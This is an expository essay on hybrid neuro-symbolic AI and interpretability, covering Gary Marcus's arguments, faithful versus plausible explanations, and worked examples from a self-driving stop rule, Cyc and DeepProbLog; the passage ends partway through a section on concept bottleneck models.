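# Hybrid neuro-symbolic AI and interpretable decisions: Gary Marcus's proposal and its critics

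## Neural networks, rules, and what it means to inspect a decision

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols. The resulting programs are also called hybrid systems. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that trustworthy AI must combine neural networks with symbols, rules and knowledge. Many researchers add that hybrids make decisions easier to inspect, because a person can read which symbols and rules led to an output. Some critics reply that systems should learn whatever structure they need, and others that adding rules still leaves much of a system opaque. Judging these arguments requires understanding how neural and symbolic programs work and what people mean by "interpretable".

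### How a neural network reaches an output

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers. A picture from a car's dashboard camera, for example, enters as a list of brightness values, which pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and another adjustable number, b, and applies a fixed function, f, to the sum. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Often f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 0.8 and 0.1, weights 0.5 and −1.2, and b at zero, the sum is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, which then goes on to the next layer. The last layer produces the answer, such as a score of 0.9 for "this picture contains a red light".

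Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions the network performs well, but no step has attached a meaning to any weight. The effect of the −1.2 above depends on all the weights before and after it, so it does not stand for "how much redness matters". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others and that most neurons seem to perform several functions at once. An engineer can print every weight and still be unable to tell why the picture scored 0.9. This inability to tell why a system produced an output is called opacity.

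Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out, and they have recovered some readable fragments. OpenAI trained small language models while forcing most of their weights to zero, and found in one of them a tiny circuit that closes a Python string with the right quotation mark. The circuit detects the opening mark, classifies it as single or double, and copies the type to the end. It kept working when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they cut the circuit's few connections. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B, chooses between "like" and "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly when the researchers held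 all the other neurons at their average activity.

These are narrow behaviours, and each took a research project to decode. Large parts of OpenAI's small models remain unexplained. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to explain fully how networks work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it has since shifted towards research that can help safety work within about 18 months. An inspector therefore cannot yet explain a decision by a network of practical size just by reading its weights.

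### How a rule-based program reaches a conclusion

To build a symbolic system, a programmer first chooses symbols and defines what each stands for, then writes rules over them. A driving program might contain the rules "if red light or pedestrian, then stop" and "if stop and the car is moving, then brake". Given the facts that the light is red, there is no pedestrian and the car is moving, the program finds that the first rule's condition holds and adds "stop" to those facts. The second rule's condition now holds too, so the program concludes "brake".

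The trace is the record of these steps. It records that the light was red, so the program concluded "stop" by the first rule, and that the car was moving, so it then concluded "brake" by the second. Anyone who knows the words can follow it. A reader can also question it, for example by asking why the first rule leaves out cyclists, and can change a rule and rerun the program to see what changes.

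The drawback of rules is that somebody has to supply the facts they apply to. A camera produces pixels, and no programmer can write down which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Neural networks are good at recognizing such patterns, which is one reason to combine them with rules.

### A car that must stop

The running example is a simple hybrid described by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) and taken from an earlier paper, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). A neural network receives a dashcam image and outputs probabilities for a few concepts, named intermediate symbols such as "red light" and "pedestrian". A symbolic part, the inference layer, then applies the rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian and may go otherwise.

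For one image, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian". In one common design, the inference layer treats the two as independent, calculates the probability of each combination, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations for which the rule requires a stop.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
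| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three "stop" rows sum to 0.92, so the car stops.

Everything in the table is open to inspection. A passenger who asks why the car stopped can learn that the "red light" concept scored high and that the rule turns a red light into a stop. How the network got from the pixels to the 0.9 is as opaque as before. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They say that the trace correctly describes the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced its symbols. They regard such systems as typically interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read the computation itself without a separate explanation, provided that the symbolic reasoning stays limited in complexity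 and the network uses each symbol in the sense that people give it. The second condition can fail without any sign in the car's driving, for instance if "red light" also comes to score high for pedestrians.

### What people mean by "interpretable"

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which still shapes the discussion, showed that researchers have used "interpretability" for several different properties. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations that come afterwards, and he divided transparency into three kinds.

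Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through, in reasonable time, every calculation that leads to the output. The car's rule easily meets this standard because the table above is the whole computation, but the network requires far too many multiplications. Because simulatability depends on size, Lipton doubted that rule lists and decision trees always have it. He also noted that size can mean the size of the model or the amount of computation needed for one decision. A decision tree may have thousands of branches while any single case follows only a short path through them, so a person might be able to check one decision without being able to take in the whole model.

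A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, even if the whole model would take a reader a long time to work through. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might cover all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The label "pedestrian" has this kind of meaning, but a weight of −1.2 deep in the network does not. Even labelled parts can mislead. In Lipton's example, a simple statistical model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

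Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. A hybrid gains little transparency of this kind because, even if its rule is fixed, its network still learns by the same trial and adjustment as other networks.

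A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a model's output, leaving the model unchanged. The explanation may be a written justification from a second model, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the score, or a list of similar past cases. For the car, a heat map might highlight the traffic signal. Such explanations can be useful, and Lipton observed that people explain their own decisions this way, without any access to what their brains did. He also warned that a system tuned to satisfy its audience may give plausible but misleading explanations.

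Distinguishing explanation from understanding makes the complaint about networks more exact. The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable in the ordinary scientific sense. The full list of weights, inputs and multiplications entails the 0.9. A longer explanation is harder to understand, but it is still an explanation, just as a conclusion still follows when someone replaces one premise with twenty that jointly imply it. On their account, to interpret is to turn an explanation into another that people can understand better. The car's designers have done this for the last step of the decision and left the earlier ones in their original form.

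### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and gives the judge reasons that sound right but played no part in the calculation. The judge may well be worse off than with no reasons.

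Asking users does not show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight misdescribes the computation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as decisive and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

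They also insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test, and hybrids show why. In the car above, the rule computes the action every time, so a trace that cites the rule is faithful to that step. Marconato and colleagues describe another design in which the rule serves only as a penalty during training, and the network alone chooses the action afterward. The same rule printed beside each decision would be just as readable, but it would not describe what the system did.

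### Four questions an inspector may ask

People want different things from an explanation. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) sorted the questions users might ask an AI system into nine types, including why, why not, what if, and how well the system performs. They then used the list in interviews with 20 designers at IBM. Someone inspecting a decision mostly needs to know four things: why the system gave this output, what would have changed it, what the system will do in new cases, and whether the output is correct. Disputes about hybrid systems often depend on which of these questions a speaker has in mind, because a trace can fully answer one and give little information about another.

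A trace is best at explaining why a system produced a particular output. For example, it can show that a car stopped because "red light" scored 0.9 and the rule requires a stop for a red light. The trace doesn't explain why "red light" scored 0.9.

"What would have changed it?" has an exact answer for changes to the symbols. If "red light" had scored 0.1 and "pedestrian" had stayed at 0.2, the probability of a stop would have been 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the car would have driven on. If "pedestrian" had fallen to zero and "red light" had stayed at 0.9, the car would still have stopped. Which changes to the image, such as a different angle or a wet lens, would have changed the 0.9 depends on the network.

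Fluent explanations can fail to show what would change a model's answer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers had one model predict how a language model would respond to altered versions of its input, with and without the language model's explanation of its own behaviour. The explanations helped none of the five predicting models. After the researchers trained the language models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would have made a difference.

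For someone deciding whether to put a car on the road, what matters most is how the system will behave in new cases. Researchers test whether an explanation helps with this by giving it to a person or a model and asking for a prediction of the system's output on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that this tests whether an explanation is useful rather than whether it is faithful, and cautions that a language model can predict the output without using the explanation. The car's rule determines what happens for every combination of symbols, including combinations that never came up in training. It doesn't determine how the network will score a pedestrian in fog, so predicting what the car will do on a foggy road requires testing the network.

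Whether the output is correct is a further question, since a faithful trace may lead from a false symbol to a wrong action. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people check the answer. Their model example is a program that reports that a maze can be solved and draws the path. A person can follow the path in seconds without solving the maze or knowing how the program found it. Most explanations in use instead show which factors most influenced a prediction, which does not help the person tell whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tests of people deciding with AI advice. The explanations allowed such checking in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They also did better together in three of the other 24 tests, but in those three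 the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough to produce the improvement without any explanation.

Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters little to a person making a single decision, though they accept that it may help engineers debug a system. The car's trace falls somewhere between the maze and the list of factors. It can't prove that the light was red, but it identifies the one thing to check, and a passenger with a clear view of the junction can do that at a glance.

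## Marcus and Davis's case for hybrid systems

Marcus first based his case for hybrids on generalization, meaning how a learner handles cases unlike those in its training. He later added arguments about reliability and trust. He and Davis write much less about the claim that hybrids make decisions easier to inspect. These arguments need separate evidence, because a system might handle new cases well without being interpretable, or show every step of its reasoning and still be wrong.

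### Rules that hold for every value

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus restates the central idea of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), that intelligent systems need operations over variables. In school algebra, for example, a variable such as x is a placeholder, an instance such as 3 is a particular value, and a binding ties one to the other, so that x is 3 for the moment. An operation such as y = x + 2 then applies to any value of x, including numbers nobody has tried, and ordinary software works on new inputs for the same reason. In the 2001 book, Marcus also called for structured representations, such as a tree showing which clause of a sentence sits inside which, and for records of individuals, which let a system follow one person or object as its properties change.

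Marcus believes people have this ability from infancy. In a 1999 experiment, he and three colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllables in a fixed pattern, such as "la ta ta". After about two minutes, the infants could recognize the pattern in strings made entirely of new syllables.

Simple neural networks did badly on a comparable test. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) describes experiments from 1997 in which he trained networks to return the number they received, f(x) = x. The numbers were in binary, with one neuron per digit, and every training example was even. The networks then copied other even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones. For example, they returned 14 (1110) for 15 (1111). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so training had only rewarded a 0 from the last output neuron, and that neuron gave 0 for odd numbers too. A person would treat the last digit like the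 others. Adding neurons or layers did not help.

Those networks were tiny by present standards. Marcus also acknowledged that convolution, a design that applies the same detector at every position in an image, solves the matching problem for objects that move around a picture. The training examples fit "copy the number but end it in 0" as well as they fit "copy the number". The experiment shows that such networks, unlike people, do not tend to learn the more general rule from these examples, but it does not show that no network can learn it.

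In the 2020 paper, Marcus allows that a network might manipulate symbols by implementing variables and operations in its neurons, and that researchers might build such a network without realizing it. He would count it as a victory for symbols as well as for networks if the parts of a successful network turned out to correspond to variables, bindings and operations, and as a defeat for symbols if none did. Finding out requires reverse engineering the network, which researchers have so far managed only for fragments of language models.

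This concession matters for anyone who wants to inspect decisions, because a network could hold its variables in millions of unlabelled weights and generalize perfectly, yet be no easier to inspect than before. So even if Marcus is right about generalization, people can read a system's decisions only if its symbols are explicit and in a form they recognize.

### Trust as reliability

By 2018 Marcus had widened the argument into ten concerns about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He wrote that deep learning needs too much data, transfers poorly to changed conditions, handles hierarchical structure and open-ended inference badly, lacks transparency, and makes little use of existing knowledge. He also wrote that it cannot by itself distinguish causation from correlation, relies on the world being stable, gives answers that people cannot fully trust, and is hard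 to engineer with.

Much of Marcus's evidence came from trained systems that failed after small changes. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus saw many of the ten concerns as extensions of the failure in his number-copying experiment. He said the main reason to look for other methods was the difficulty of generalizing beyond the training examples.

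Transparency is the fifth concern on Marcus's list. He observed that a programmer can name a variable "last_character_typed", while the developer of a network can identify a value only by its position, such as a certain node in a certain layer. He thought this could be a liability in medical diagnosis and financial trading, where users may want to know how a system reached a decision, and he noted that opacity can hide bias. But he wrote that the importance of transparency in the long run "remains unclear". Opacity might not matter if a system were robust and self-contained enough, though engineers might need transparency to find faults if they wanted to use the system as part of a larger one. He went on to propose hybrids for a different reason, which was that deep learning is good at classifying what a system perceives and symbolic systems are good at inference and abstraction.

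Marcus and Davis's book *Rebooting AI*, published the following year, centred on trust. It opened with promises that AI companies had failed to keep. Driverless cars still needed human safety drivers, and IBM's Watson missed diagnoses as obvious as a heart attack in a patient with chest pain. *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (Marcus and Davis, 2019), a newspaper essay published that September, gave the example of Amazon's facial recognition system, which compared all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and found 28 matches, all false.

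Marcus and Davis thought trust depended heavily on engineering. In a book excerpt included in The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, they recommend safety margins, backup systems and fail-safes, none of which requires anyone to understand a particular decision. Engineers who expect a lift to carry half a ton build it to carry five tons. Similarly, if 99.9999% accuracy would be good enough for a car's pedestrian detector, its makers should aim for 99.99999%.

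In the interview printed with the excerpt, The Economist asked Marcus whether people should reject AI for critical uses because it cannot explain its conclusions. He answered that the larger problem was that AI "simply isn't trustworthy enough", and that the key was validation, meaning sound ways to establish that a system will work in both ordinary and unusual conditions. He called the search for explainable AI "a bandage" for people who cannot make software perfect and want at least to know why it makes mistakes so that they can fix it. He thought that demanding explanations for this purpose might be the best option for now. Marcus and Davis expressed a similar view in InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*. Asked what would make AI safe and trustworthy, they named good engineering, common sense, an understanding of human values, and regulation, but did not mention explanation.

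This makes explanation mainly a tool for engineers. It is close to the use for faithful explanations that Fok and Weld accepted, but differs from the idea that a passenger or patient should be able to understand each decision.

### Four steps towards robust AI

In the 2020 paper, Marcus turned the book's proposal into a research programme for "robust" AI. People could count on such a system to apply what it knows across many kinds of problem, as they would expect of an ordinary adult. He proposed four steps: a hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge, reasoning, and cognitive models.

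The hybrid architecture combines learning with operations over variables. Marcus wanted both because rules over variables extend to new cases, but a system still needs a way to learn them. As working examples, he cited Google Search, which combined neural language models with a large symbolic database of facts, and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searched a tree of possible moves and used networks to estimate the value of positions, and it played better than its networks did alone. These examples support the claim that hybrids work, but they are weak evidence that people can understand them. AlphaGo's tree shows which moves the program considered, but the reasons for preferring one position to another remain inside the networks.

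Marcus also answered three objections to symbols. The first was that neuroscientists have found no symbol-manipulating machinery in the brain. He replied that they may yet find it, that the behaviour of infants suggests it exists, and that computers could use it even if brains do not, just as they use arithmetic chips that people lack. The second was that hybrids had failed in the past, and he responded by pointing to the systems already in use. The third was that symbolic search cannot cope with large problems. He accepted that this difficulty was real, but he saw Google's database and the computer checking of software and hardware designs as signs of progress.

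The second step, knowledge, supplies general truths for the architecture to work on. Marcus wanted much of it to be abstract and causal. People know that liquid will probably escape from a broken bottle, whatever the bottle's size, colour or type of drink. The knowledge must also allow exceptions to general rules, such as penguins, which are birds but do not fly. With Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, Marcus had written general axioms about containers, such as that a closed container completely surrounds an inner cavity. He hoped that a robot with such axioms could work out how an unfamiliar kettle pours, even one with a nearly hidden spout, without storing separate facts about every kettle. He expected a system to learn most of what it knows, but argued that it should start with basic frameworks for time, space and causality, because a learner that already knows something has fewer possibilities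 to search.

Reasoning then produces conclusions that nobody has stored. A system given the rule that all humans are mortal can apply it to Plato, Euripides or a stranger without a separate fact about each. Marcus's best example was Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that Doug Lenat and his team have written by hand in formal logic since 1984. Given the story of *Romeo and Juliet*, Cyc could draw conclusions about what the characters knew and intended at each point in the plot. But people had first translated the story into logic, and Marcus thought a system that could do this itself would be a major breakthrough.

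The fourth step does that translation. A cognitive model is a running record of the people and things in a particular situation, their properties, and what has happened to them. Someone who hears that a shelf holds two books, and then that a friend has added another, updates the record to three. Marcus tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected. When he asked where the clothes were, it produced "at my mom's house". He thought GPT-2 had learned which words tend to occur together but kept no record of the clothes.

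Current language models answer such questions easily, so the GPT-2 examples now illustrate the argument more than they support it. The underlying claim that dependable systems need explicit models of the world is harder to test, because a network might form a model of the world inside its weights. Marcus considered the four steps necessary but did not promise that they would be sufficient.

Marcus calls for far richer symbols than those of the car in the running example, which has no variable that could stand for a particular pedestrian. A car built to his plan would have rules about every person near the road and would keep a record of a child who disappeared behind a parked van. It might drive more safely, but its traces would be much longer than a four-row table.

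This paper discusses interpretability in three short passages across about fifty pages of main text. In one, Marcus praises Cyc's conclusions for being interpretable as well as sophisticated. In another, he complains that language models offer no obvious framework for "interpretable, debuggable intelligence". The third and more distinctive passage concerns GPT-2, which suggested a lighter as a good way to light a fire, but also a dry cotton ball to cover the fuse. Marcus doubts that a system with such a confused notion of fire would be consistent enough for anyone to interpret. On this view, explicit symbols are not enough for a good explanation, because the system must also use its concepts coherently.

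### Cyc and the step-by-step answer

Explanation is much more prominent in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which Marcus wrote with Cyc's founder. It comes first in the paper's list of 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. The system should be able to recount the reasoning behind any answer. A user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should reach increasingly basic knowledge and finally facts that the system takes as given, with a known source for every item. Lenat and Marcus admit that people rarely hold one another to this standard, but they say it is expected in science and in important decisions about health or money.

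They show how Cyc's kind of reasoning works with a small example. A parent sees their daughter take her first step. Is the parent smiling? The system has the following rules of thumb, among others:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- When someone you love accomplishes something significant, and you find out, it makes you happy.
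- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program first assumes the opposite of what it has to prove, that the parent is not smiling. It then combines statements two at a time. "A daughter is a child" and "people love their children" give "people love their daughters", and adding the facts of the scene gives "this parent loves this daughter". After about half a dozen more steps, the program derives a contradiction, so the assumption must be false and the parent is smiling. The list of steps faithfully explains why the program reached this conclusion.

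The logic is sound, but the rules are true only most of the time, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Lenat and Marcus warn that errors become more likely as the chain grows. For example, if each of ten independent steps holds 95% of the time, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. The trace does not remove this risk, but it shows readers which assumptions to question. Cyc also collects arguments on both sides and ranks the more specific ones higher. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, and most people in Vitoria speak Basque at home, Cyc will rank that above the general rule that Spaniards speak Spanish at home.

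Speed is the main technical obstacle. A logic that can express nearly everything people say, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, makes general proof search extremely slow. Cyc addresses this with more than 1,100 specialized reasoners. One stores chains of locations in advance, so it can confirm in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way.

Lenat and Marcus propose five ways to combine a system like Cyc with language models. Cyc could flag false statements in a language model's output, and it could generate large numbers of common-sense statements for training future models. Language models could translate English into Cyc's logic to supply it with new rules. Cyc could also draw further conclusions from a conversation and pass them back to the language model. Finally, it could supply explanations and sources for conclusions that the language model cannot justify.

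A hybrid system can be dependable only if it translates natural language into logic well. When GPT-3, an early language model, translated a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logic, the formula looked nearly right but had the date, not the person, touching the object. A reasoner that accepted such a formula could produce a flawless trace from a false starting point. Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to correct these translations before using them.

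Their proposal about explanations blurs the difference between justifying an answer and explaining how a model produced it, which matters to anyone inspecting the system. If a language model gives an answer and Cyc then finds a chain of reasoning that supports it, the chain may be a good reason to believe the answer, but it is only a post-hoc explanation. Whether this is a drawback depends on what people want to know. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc was given statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious, and searched for biological chains that could account for them. One chain led from a mutation through a gene and a protein to early-onset osteoporosis. It also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patients' records. The chain was useful to them because they wanted to understand the disease. Someone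 auditing a language model for bias would need to know how the model itself computed its answers.

### The case as Belle and Marcus restate it

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, give the most recent full version of the case. Vaishak Belle is a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh. He and Marcus describe six limits of purely neural models:

1. **Structured reasoning.** Networks recognize patterns well but struggle to reason in several nested parts, and they cannot reliably separate causes from correlations.
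2. **Data.** They need large amounts of it, which many applications do not have.
3. **Knowledge.** Engineers cannot easily add what experts, or people in general, already know.
4. **Explainability.** People find it hard to understand how a network reached a specific prediction.
5. **Guarantees.** A network assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and it may predict one that breaks a required constraint.
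6. **Changing conditions.** Performance drops, sometimes disastrously, when the world differs from the training data.

Explainability is one of six items, as it was one of ten in 2018, and Belle and Marcus are cautious about the remedy. They say that explicit symbols would "possibly aid in transparency", and they call hybrids the most promising path for applications that need explainability, structured knowledge and trustworthiness. Their firmest claim is about correctness and the use of existing knowledge, not explanation. They write that it is hard to imagine any approach except a neuro-symbolic one dealing rigorously with both, unless one believes that larger networks will solve everything.

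Their definition of the field is also very broad. It includes both AlphaGeometry, in which a language model and a symbolic deduction engine together search for geometry proofs, and language models that use code interpreters. They even see the spirit of neuro-symbolic modelling in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because its designers built geometric constraints into it. Such constraints may make a network more accurate, but they don't provide a list of the rules behind each prediction. An inspector who knows only that a system is "neuro-symbolic" in this broad sense therefore knows little about whether it has a trace to read.

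Belle and Marcus caution that hybrids are no "magic bullet" for general-purpose AI or for trustworthiness. They think hybrids are probably necessary for progress, because reliable answers about the world require models of it, but not sufficient. They also report two problems directly relevant to inspection. A network trained with a rule in its objective may still break that rule afterwards. Networks can also learn properties their designers did not intend, a point for which they cite the 2023 paper that introduced the driving example. They hope future systems will deal with both problems, but consider them a concern today.

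### The interpretability argument in seven premises

Neither Marcus nor Davis sets out the argument about interpretability in full. Its parts are scattered over these works, and some remain unstated. A version that gives it a fair chance runs as follows:

1. People who rely on, repair or audit an important decision need to know why the system made it.
2. A neural network alone does not let them find out, because its weights and neurons have no stated meanings.
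3. The symbolic part of a hybrid works with explicit symbols and rules, and its trace records the ones that produced the output.
4. The symbols mean what their labels say.
5. People can follow the trace.
6. The symbolic part does enough of the work for its trace to explain the decision, even though a network supplied some of the symbols.
7. No other approach offers as much insight at an acceptable cost.

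If the first six premises hold, people can inspect a hybrid's decisions better than those of a neural network alone. The advice that developers should build hybrids where decisions matter also depends on the seventh premise.

Marcus stated the first two premises in 2018, although he was unsure how much the need for explanation would matter in the long run. Lenat and Marcus give the best support for the third, since Cyc records every fact and rule behind each of its arguments. But Cyc has no neural network. Its staff write each symbol and rule by hand and check it before use, so the labels have the meanings that people gave them, and the trace leads back to statements that a person entered. A hybrid that learns to recognize pedestrians from images has neither advantage. Premises 4 and 6 cause little trouble in Cyc, but they are the ones most at risk in a hybrid, and the unintended properties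 that Belle and Marcus mention directly threaten premise 4.

Marcus and his co-authors write less about whether people can follow a trace. Lenat and Marcus ask for explanations that are concise and suited to what the user already knows. They describe Cyc's English as stilted but readable and note that its arguments often run to a hundred steps, but they report no test of how well readers understand them. On premise 7, Marcus and his co-authors argue mainly that hybrids can do things networks cannot. They leave open whether researchers could get the same insight by decoding a trained network or by using a simpler model without a network.

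## How hybrid systems produce a readable decision

Unlike Cyc, a hybrid that works from images must get its symbols from a neural network. Researchers who call such systems interpretable by design argue that a person can still read the steps from those symbols to the system's answer. Their best evidence is how the systems work. This is easiest to see in DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with logical rules, because one of its test problems needs no rule more complicated than addition.

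### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses a neural network and a rule to add two handwritten digits, each given as an image. The network takes one image at a time and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The rule states that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z equals A + B. These letters are variables in Marcus's sense, so a single rule covers any two images and all 100 pairs of digits. The statement "X shows the digit A" is a neural predicate, which works in the rule like any other statement except that its probability comes from the network.

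Suppose the network gives the left image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and the right image 0.9 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 2. A user asks how likely it is that the sum is 7. DeepProbLog works this out in four steps:

1. It replaces the rule's variables with the actual images and digits, keeping only the cases that bear on the question, and runs the network whenever it reaches a neural predicate.
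2. It rewrites these cases as one logical formula. The sum is 7 if the left image is a 3 and the right a 4, or if the left is a 5 and the right a 2. (Other pairs, such as 6 and 1, have zero probability here.)
3. It compiles the formula into a diagram whose structure ensures that no possibility counts twice.
4. It works up through the diagram, multiplying probabilities at each "and" and adding them at each "or".

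The result is P(sum = 7) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. There are few enough possibilities to list them all.

| Left image | Right image | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The trace here is a list of weighted derivations, whereas Cyc's argument about the smiling parent was a single chain of steps. Reading the images as 3 and 4 accounts for 97% of the probability of a 7 (0.72 out of 0.74), and reading them as 5 and 2 accounts for the other 3%, so a reader can ignore the second derivation. As with the car, a reader can also work out exactly what a change in the symbols would do. If someone establishes that the left image is a 5, the probability of a 7 drops to 0.1 and that of a 9 rises to 0.9. The rule always adds correctly, so any mistake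 in the sum must come from the network's reading of the digits.

### How a wrong sum trains the network

Manhaeve and colleagues trained the system on pairs of digit images labelled only with the sum of the two digits, so the network could learn only from the error in the sum.

For each pair, the program calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it currently gives to the correct sum. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. If the correct sum is 7, the loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. Because the program reached 0.74 by adding and multiplying, it can use calculus to find how much each of the network's outputs affects that probability. Raising the left image's score for "3" by a small amount raises the probability of a 7 by 0.9 times that amount, because a 3 must be paired with a 4 to make 7, and the network gives the 4 a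 probability of 0.9. For "5" the factor is only 0.1. The program passes these factors to the network, and ordinary training adjusts the weights. The rules work without access to the weights, and Manhaeve and colleagues describe the logical and neural sides as black boxes to each other.

Given that the sum is 7, the probability that the left image is a 3 is 0.72/0.74, or 0.97. Training therefore pushes the network's 0.8 for "3" up towards 0.97, as if someone had supplied that figure as a label. If the correct sum were 9, only 5 and 4 would fit, and training would push the network away from the 3 it had rated most likely and towards the 5. Marra and colleagues describe a newer method that trains networks directly on such inferred labels, and note that it produces the same adjustments as long as the program calculates the probabilities exactly.

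The network learned to recognize digits from many pairs of images. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than a conventional network that sorted each pair into one of the 19 possible sums. The conventional network could not handle inputs of varying length. With a small change to its program, DeepProbLog could also read a row of digits as a longer number. After training on single digits, it added three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because errors in recognizing digits compound. Marcus expected this kind of generalization from operations over variables.

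Manhaeve and colleagues also used networks for larger decisions. For arithmetic word problems with three numbers each, the program fixed the overall procedure, and networks chose the order of the numbers and the operations to apply. The system solved 96% to 97% of the problems. A reader could see from its record that it had, say, subtracted 3 from 8 and doubled the result, and could compare those steps with the text of the problem. The record would not show which words led a network to choose subtraction.

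### Concepts that a person can correct

In DeepProbLog, the network learns what "3" means only through the sums, and labelling only the answers sometimes allows it to learn unintended meanings. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues labelled the symbols directly in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

One of Koh and colleagues' models grades the severity of arthritis in a knee x-ray. It has two stages, written as ŷ = f(g(x)). The network g turns the x-ray x into ten numbers, one for each clinical concept, such as bone spurs or narrowing of the joint space. The function f turns those ten numbers into the predicted grade ŷ. Since f has no other input, the x-ray can affect the grade only through the ten concepts, which is why the design is called a bottleneck. Training requires x-rays that radiologists have labeled with both the concepts and the grade, but the finished model needs only the x-ray.

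Developers can train the two stages in three ways. In an independent bottleneck, f learns from the radiologists' concept values and g learns separately to predict them. In a sequential bottleneck, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes. A joint bottleneck trains both stages together to minimize

error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network with no reason to keep its ten numbers in line with their labels.

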